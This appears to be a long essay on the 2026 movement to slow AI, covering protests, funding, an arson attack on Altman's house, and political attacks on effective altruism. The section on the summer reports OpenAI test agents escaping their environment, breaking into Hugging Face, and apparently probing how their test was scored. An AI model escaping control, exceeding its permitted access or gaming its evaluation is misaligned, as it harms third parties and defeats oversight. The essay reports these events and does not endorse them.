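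The clearest disagreement is about slowing AI down. Most of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey favoured it, as did many voters in the two forum polls, and the summit's leaders wanted more advocacy. Yet the largest funder gives campaigns for a pause little or no support. The surveys didn't include a question about whether to fund such campaigns, which makes the funder's choice harder to criticise. Someone who supports a global pause might think PauseAI is a poor way to get one, or prefer to spend the same sum persuading diplomats. Researchers could find out by asking members to divide a fixed AI budget between research, policy and public campaigns.

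The balance may change as employees of AI companies begin to give their shares away. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's founders had pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth, and that its staff had promised shares worth billions of dollars. These donations would make the field less dependent on Moskovitz. But any of these donors who funded a campaign for a pause would be trying to stop the business that made them rich.

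## 2026: wider protest coalitions and political attack

Pull the Plug, a British group that campaigns against AI, launched in January 2026. Its organisers told the Guardian that their anonymous funder works in the AI industry, according to a copy of the article in Formosa Deportiva. The founders are Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion. They want citizens' assemblies to make legally binding decisions about how AI should develop.

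In late February, Pull the Plug and PauseAI led a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* gives an estimate of 300 people at the march's peak. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a closing discussion meeting. Both figures are tiny for a London protest, but PauseAI's protest there the previous summer drew only a few dozen people. PauseAI (2026) called the February march the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI.

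Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's international organisation, told the crowd that they disagreed about many things but had all concluded that AI should slow down. PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction and autonomous weapons. Rachael Kent, a lecturer who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Three picture-book authors and illustrators came because companies were training models on artists' work, and many other marchers worried about data centres' water use. A man with a master's degree in computational intelligence doubted that today's models could cause a catastrophe, but he did not want to end up as a paperclip, a reference to Bostrom's story in which a machine with the wrong goal turns everything into paperclips.

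In January Transformer had reported doubts that such people could agree on a single goal, but the London march didn't require them to. PauseAI wanted the heads of AI companies to publicly support a pause, Pull the Plug wanted citizens' assemblies, and a musician in the crowd wanted AI licensed only for worthwhile uses. People with these different goals can march together, but they may not be able to support the same law. A citizens' assembly might decide to protect illustrators and let companies go on building larger models, which would be a success for Pull the Plug but a failure for PauseAI.

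### A promise with a condition

The next march, in San Francisco in March, had a narrower demand. Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) reports that nearly 200 people walked from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI under the banner "Stop the AI Race". They wanted each company to promise to pause if all the others did, the same promise Michaël Trazzi had sought from DeepMind during his hunger strike. Holly Elmore gave a speech. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the crowd as mostly men, nearly all white and very earnest. Some of their signs made sense only to insiders. One demanded a pause from anyone who wasn't "CONSISTENTLY CANDID", the phrase OpenAI's directors had used about Sam Altman in 2023.

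The precise demand also attracted people who would not have joined a general protest against AI. Sloan (2026) says he was one of them in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, written after a second march in San Francisco on 11 July, and calls the demand elegant. But the promise would apply only if every major AI company in the world credibly made it, so a single refusal, for instance by a company in China, would release all the others. A chief executive who expects such a refusal can make the promise without expecting to have to act on it. The promise would still be useful, because it would put on record that the companies would rather not race, and governments could then try to arrange what the companies say they want.

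OpenAI later said that its agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, starting on the day the marchers gathered outside its office.

### The attack on Altman's house

Between three and four in the morning on 10 April, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. They reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack that listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. Within 48 hours police also arrested two people for shooting at the house, and released them while the investigation continued. The two reportedly had no connection to the 20-year-old.

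PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack" and that violence against anyone was the opposite of what it stood for. Transformer found that people who follow AI closely also quickly condemned the attack, while many outsiders seemed thrilled. Some asked on Instagram, under their full names, where they could contribute to bail.

Transformer suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of warning people about extinction before building a broad movement that could turn their fear into political action. One suspect's case is not enough to test this claim, and he had apparently already found a group that offered lawful protests and petitions. Transformer is more convincing on the reasoning that could lead a person to arson. Someone who believes that everyone will die unless AI development stops, and that only results matter, could see burning down one house as the lesser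 evil. Even on those terms the calculation is bad, because OpenAI would carry on without Altman, its rivals would carry on without OpenAI, and governments would have a reason to treat every protester as a threat.

Fear of extinction was not the only motive for violence against the industry in 2026. In April somebody fired shots into an Indianapolis politician's home in protest at plans for data centres. In September vandals smashed windows at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and left graffiti about burning data centres. Mauro Lubrano, who studies political violence at Leiden, told the Guardian that attacks would probably become more common if governments ignored demands for a say over AI.

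PauseAI and Pull the Plug also disagree about peaceful law-breaking and disruption. In the autumn, four Pull the Plug members interrupted an industry dinner in London where an Nvidia executive was due to speak, and posted the video on Instagram. One of them had previously glued herself to roads in climate protests. Fournes called such direct action "extremely counterproductive" because it lets AI companies portray their critics as criminals. In August, Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters, apparently the first person jailed for direct action against AI.

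### What changed in the summer

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI said the unreleased model involved was a research prototype that it had since deactivated and encrypted (Fortune, 2026). According to Fortune, several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's own rules, at which the company had promised to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed this by the end of July.

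Members of Congress reacted quickly. The Stanford Review reports that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the attack as his reason. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended version of his FRONTIER Act the same day.

*Pacing the Frontier*, the letter from about 1,300 employees of AI companies, appeared five days later. Dario Amodei and his co-founders Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan and Benjamin Mann signed it, and Anthropic endorsed it as a company. This was a big change from October 2025, when none of the heads of the leading American AI companies would sign Max Tegmark's call for a ban on superintelligence. The signatories also included people few would consider protesters, such as Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

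But the letter was easier to sign than Tegmark's statement, because a company can want tools for slowing development without agreeing to use them soon. The full title of rationalist blogger Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* describes the letter as a call for "being able to" pace the frontier. In its endorsement, Anthropic says tools are needed to slow development deliberately.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several insiders then supported him publicly. Evan Hubinger, a former MIRI researcher who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its alignment methods, wrote the same day that he saw a more than 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within ten years.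 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over similar fears, reposted Coxon's thread within minutes. Two days later Leo Gao, an alignment researcher with five years at OpenAI, wrote that AI might kill everyone and that "we need to slow down". Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace on 12 September, and Altman said soon afterwards that losing control of the future to AI was one of two outcomes the world had to avoid.

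These posts make it harder to separate work inside AI companies from public campaigning. Hubinger and Gao had taken the kind of job that 80,000 Hours recommended, and in September they used their positions to warn the public. Advocates of either approach can cite the posts in their favor, as they can Jan Leike's resignation in 2024. Newspapers would have paid far less attention to the same warnings from an outsider, but most of these people spoke up only after a very public failure, and some were still working on the technology they feared.

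PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face attack, then reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, nearly 14 times the rate before the attack. PauseAI also organised protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, which probably brought in some of the newcomers. Coxon's thread eventually had about 175 million views, or roughly 250,000 for each volunteer who signed up that week.

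Not all new supporters worried about extinction. Joseph Miller, who suspended his doctorate at Oxford to run PauseAI's British branch, found it easier than ever to hand out flyers outside Brixton tube station. The people who stopped mentioned children who no longer learn to think and colleagues who produce sloppy work, though younger people were more likely to bring up everyone dying. In Scotland, the supporter list of a rural charity that opposes new data centres grew from 400 to 4,000.

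Some well-known environmentalists worried about both AI's present harms and the risk of extinction. The American climate campaigner Bill McKibben devoted an issue of his newsletter to AI. In *A human environmentalism*, he objects to AI's pollution, its threat to jobs and the chance that it will kill most or all of humanity, and says it takes much of the meaning out of being human. He does not seem to think he has to choose between the two concerns, which fits the survey experiments on crowding out.

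### Irreplaceable and the college walkouts

Irreplaceable, an American advocacy group, began a much more professional campaign on 28 August, between the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation. It has three demands: a say for ordinary people in how companies use AI, a stake for them in an economy that works for everyone, and a slowdown that prevents AI systems from posing an existential risk. Its home page begins with jobs, children and electricity bills. Existential risk appears under the third demand, although the page also accuses technology executives of openly building "a doomsday machine".

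Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets out a timetable for having binding federal rules in force by 1 January 2030. The group plans to recruit supporters in 2026, assemble a coalition of unions, parents, faith leaders and climate groups in 2027, and press every politician for a position during the 2028 election. The schedule is realistic for an American law but odd for people who take Coxon's warning literally, because the rules would arrive just before the decade ended.

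Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reports that veterans of the climate groups Sunrise Movement and 350.org launched the Irreplaceable campaign. It also cites The Atlantic's finding that Jeremy Ornstein, an Irreplaceable strategist, also works for the Center for AI Safety. The day before the launch, the founder of a fellowship for AI safety communicators told effective altruists that Irreplaceable had started at the Center. Irreplaceable's site lists an education fund and an action fund but no donors.

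Protos, which is openly hostile to effective altruism, emphasises the $2,000 a week that Irreplaceable offered student organisers, and quotes the charge that the group is astroturfing, or passing off a paid campaign as a popular one. Each organiser was to look after about a dozen campuses, so covering 100 colleges would take eight or nine organisers and cost under $20,000 a week, which is ordinary for an American campaign. The group's secrecy about its donors is a better reason for complaint, because a group that wants the public to decide the future of AI should tell the public who funds it, especially when its most likely backers belong to a movement that people already accuse of working behind the scenes.

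For its first big event, Irreplaceable called on students to walk out of class on 20 October and demand a freeze on AI. Its page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, lists 22 partner organisations. A few, such as Stop the AI Race, were formed in response to AI, but most of the better-known ones, including the Women's March, Public Citizen, National Nurses United and Sunrise, come from the American left. The page also quotes Hubinger, Gao, Coxon, Amodei and Altman on the danger. It quotes Bernie Sanders too, with a link to his announcement of a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI.

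The organisers wanted the freeze to last until the public had more say over AI, a share of its benefits and stronger protections, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*. A government could meet most of these conditions by taxing AI companies and giving citizens a vote, but this would not be enough for PauseAI if there were no progress on alignment.

Irreplaceable had hoped that more than 100 colleges would take part, but by the day of the walkout organisers expected more than 50 locations. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reports dozens of students at Purchase, a state college north of New York City. At Florida A&M, students talked mostly about surveillance and about software that rejects job applicants. In Boston, Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026) describes students who wanted a freeze and, alongside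 them, the president of the state teachers' union, who wanted "educators, not ed-tech". These reports give no national total, but the numbers they do give are small for a country with several thousand colleges.

Local complaints drew similar crowds without any national campaign. On the same day, a few dozen students at San Diego State marched against their university system's contract with OpenAI, which the system had renewed for $39 million after campuses cut jobs. KPBS's *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* (2026) does not mention Irreplaceable. In November, nearly 200 students walked out of an arts school in New Haven after it used AI to make a poster celebrating one of them. WSHU's *New Haven students walk out over AI* (2026) quotes students who feared for their art, their privacy and the environment. The poster gave these art students a visible grievance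 that they could raise with their principal, whereas a student who wants to freeze AI has to persuade Congress.

### Money for the midterm elections

The new campaign groups looked beyond the November 2026 midterm elections to the 2028 presidential election. Humans in Control, which Vael Gates founded in January and which was a partner in the October walkout, wants to make AI an issue in that election. The group describes itself as cross-partisan, and its long-term aim is an international agreement, with verification, not to build AI that people cannot control.

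By spring, Leading the Future, the pro-AI network of political funds, had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed to have raised $140 million. On the other side, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift in February to Public First, an advocacy group that wants more regulation. According to the Stanford Review, Public First supplies most of the money for a political fund called Jobs and Democracy. Much of the election money on both sides therefore came from people who build AI or invest in it, and voters who wanted AI development to stop had no comparable sponsor.

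The Stanford Review also points out that Anthropic ranks first among contributors to Obernolte's campaign and second among contributors to Lieu's. American companies cannot legally donate to congressional candidates, so such rankings combine donations from employees and company-sponsored committees. They show that people at Anthropic favor these two politicians, but not whether the donations influenced the bills or whether the donors chose politicians who already agreed with them.

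### The White House against effective altruism

In September the Department of Defense posted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism" over a picture of Donald Trump saluting. It also promised that America would never be an effective-altruist country, and its head, Pete Hegseth, called the philosophy "defective altruism". Trump called the danger from AI a hoax and alleged that there was a conspiracy against data centres and that it helped only China, according to *Qué es el altruismo eficaz*, a report for the Spanish news agency EFE (Yáñez-Richards, 2026).

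A White House memo circulated the same month accused the movement of spreading doom and called its ideology globalist and sectarian, according to an Axios report relayed by Yáñez-Richards. AFP reports that the memo also accused effective altruists of preferring to save "shrimp over families". Neither Yáñez-Richards nor AFP quotes any evidence from the memo for these claims.

The administration also had more practical reasons for hostility. Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for certain purposes, and around the time of the London march OpenAI replaced it as the supplier of AI for the military's classified systems. Attacking effective altruism also meant attacking Anthropic. The administration had staked much of its economic policy on AI, so a movement that wanted to slow AI down was an opponent whatever its philosophy.

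David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was one of the main architects of the administration's AI policy, made the best-known version of the accusation when he called organisations with ties to EA a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation. Smith (2026) noted in April, in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, that Sacks had left his formal role, though AFP still described him as an adviser to Trump in November.

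Coxon's resignation spread the idea much further. DataRepublican's *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* tells the story from a right-wing perspective. Conservative influencers asked whether a post that had spread so fast was part of a campaign, looked up who funded groups such as METR, and kept finding effective altruists. This was almost inevitable because the field is so small that a search starting from almost any safety group will soon reach an EA donor.

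### Whether EA money manufactured the alarm

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, made the most detailed case. Besides the employees' letter, it counts the response to the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation as parts of one premeditated effort. Its evidence varies a great deal in quality:

| What the Stanford Review reports | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Encode AI, which helped with the employees' letter, takes money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute | Funders close to EA paid for a group behind the letter |
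| Coefficient Giving and other EA donors are among the largest funders of Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face attack with METR | The investigators depended on donors who already feared AI |
| A leader of Guidelight, the other group behind the letter, used to work for a charity that received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund | Very little, because the money went to a former employer |
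| Staff at METR and Redwood have EA Forum accounts, partners in the movement or past jobs at EA groups | They know effective altruists and probably share many of their views |
| The Wall Street Journal published its interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his thread, and Encode's lawyer reposted the thread within 15 minutes | Coxon planned the publicity, and some allies may have known in advance |

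The funding is real and worth knowing about. The timing of Coxon's interview is good evidence that he did not simply post in anger. But people who resign in protest often talk to a newspaper first, and none of this shows that anyone paid him or told him what to say. The article also reports the romantic history of Redwood's founder, which has no bearing on whether his research is accurate. It says Jaan Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, but its president is Max Tegmark. It omits that both leaders of Guidelight had worked at OpenAI, which explains their interest in the company's safety at least as well as their links to EA do.

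Critics who say that money manufactured the alarm would need evidence that people would not have been alarmed without it. The events of the summer suggest that people would have been alarmed anyway, since OpenAI confirmed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. METR investigated and reached a less frightening conclusion than would be expected from propaganda, which was that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how their test was scored.

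Americans also disliked AI before any of this happened. In spring 2026, graduating students booed speakers who praised it, including Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. The Telegraph India's *Why GenZ is hating on AI* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed data centres in their area. An NBC poll around the same time found that voters viewed AI more negatively, on balance, than the immigration enforcement agency ICE. Most of this anger concerned jobs, schools and electricity, subjects on which effective altruists had spent little.

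Sacks's version is harder to dismiss, because organisations with ties to EA do push for tougher regulation, and EA's largest funder pays for much of the policy work. The money has also shaped which fears people can express. When the agents escaped, there were already researchers who could investigate, organisers who could collect signatures and a vocabulary for losing control of AI. Effective altruists had paid for a good part of all three. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, praised these pioneers at an effective altruism conference in October, telling AFP that without them nobody would take the issue very seriously even now, though a critic could use the same remark to accuse the movement.

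Very little of the money went to street protest. Fournes has written that one significant donation would keep PauseAI going for two more months, and that it would return to relying on volunteers if funds ran out. Irreplaceable fits the accusation best, because it reportedly originated in the Center for AI Safety and has not disclosed its donors. But it launched after the Hugging Face attack and the employees' letter, so it cannot have caused the alarm they set off, and the walkouts its paid organisers arranged drew a few dozen people each.

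### The replies

The Stanford Review printed no replies from the people it named. Peter Singer, the movement's best-known defender, writes in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that he first took the Pentagon's slogan for satire, and asks how an administration that created a Department of Government Efficiency could object to effectiveness. He cites GiveWell's estimate that the more than $2.6 billion donors have sent to the charities it recommends will save over 340,000 lives, which works out to about $7,600 a life.

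The jibe about shrimp has some basis. Rethink Priorities has published estimates of how much the experiences of different species matter, which DataRepublican reads as equating 32 shrimp with one human. People farm and kill hundreds of billions of shrimp a year, so on that reading their suffering would outweigh almost everything else. DataRepublican concedes that the researchers warned against treating the numbers as the absolute worth of a life. The movement also doesn't allocate its money by these estimates, and still gives far more to global health than to animals.

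In the leader that Hindustan Times reprinted, The Economist thought it too crude to attack effective altruists as fanatics, and was impressed by how well they had predicted the progress of AI. But it agreed with critics that effective altruists' calculations give too little weight to duties such as keeping promises and looking after one's family.

On the left, The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* accepts that some effective altruists fund worthy projects, but argues that the philosophy gives the very rich a moral excuse for accumulating money and power. A former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as slightly to the right of the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil". The left's hostility could become a problem for Irreplaceable, whose partners come mostly from the left and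 may not all know about its reported connection to the Center for AI Safety.

The Centre for Effective Altruism responded by talking to the press, unlike many of the movement's leaders after FTX collapsed. Zachary Robinson, its head, told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them sincerely, and that it could explain them better. He saw the attention as an opportunity and said the movement was growing again, citing attendance at its New York conference in October. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, still thought it was good that the movement has no leader, even if its story sometimes goes untold. The drawback is that opponents can present anyone connected to the movement as representative of it.
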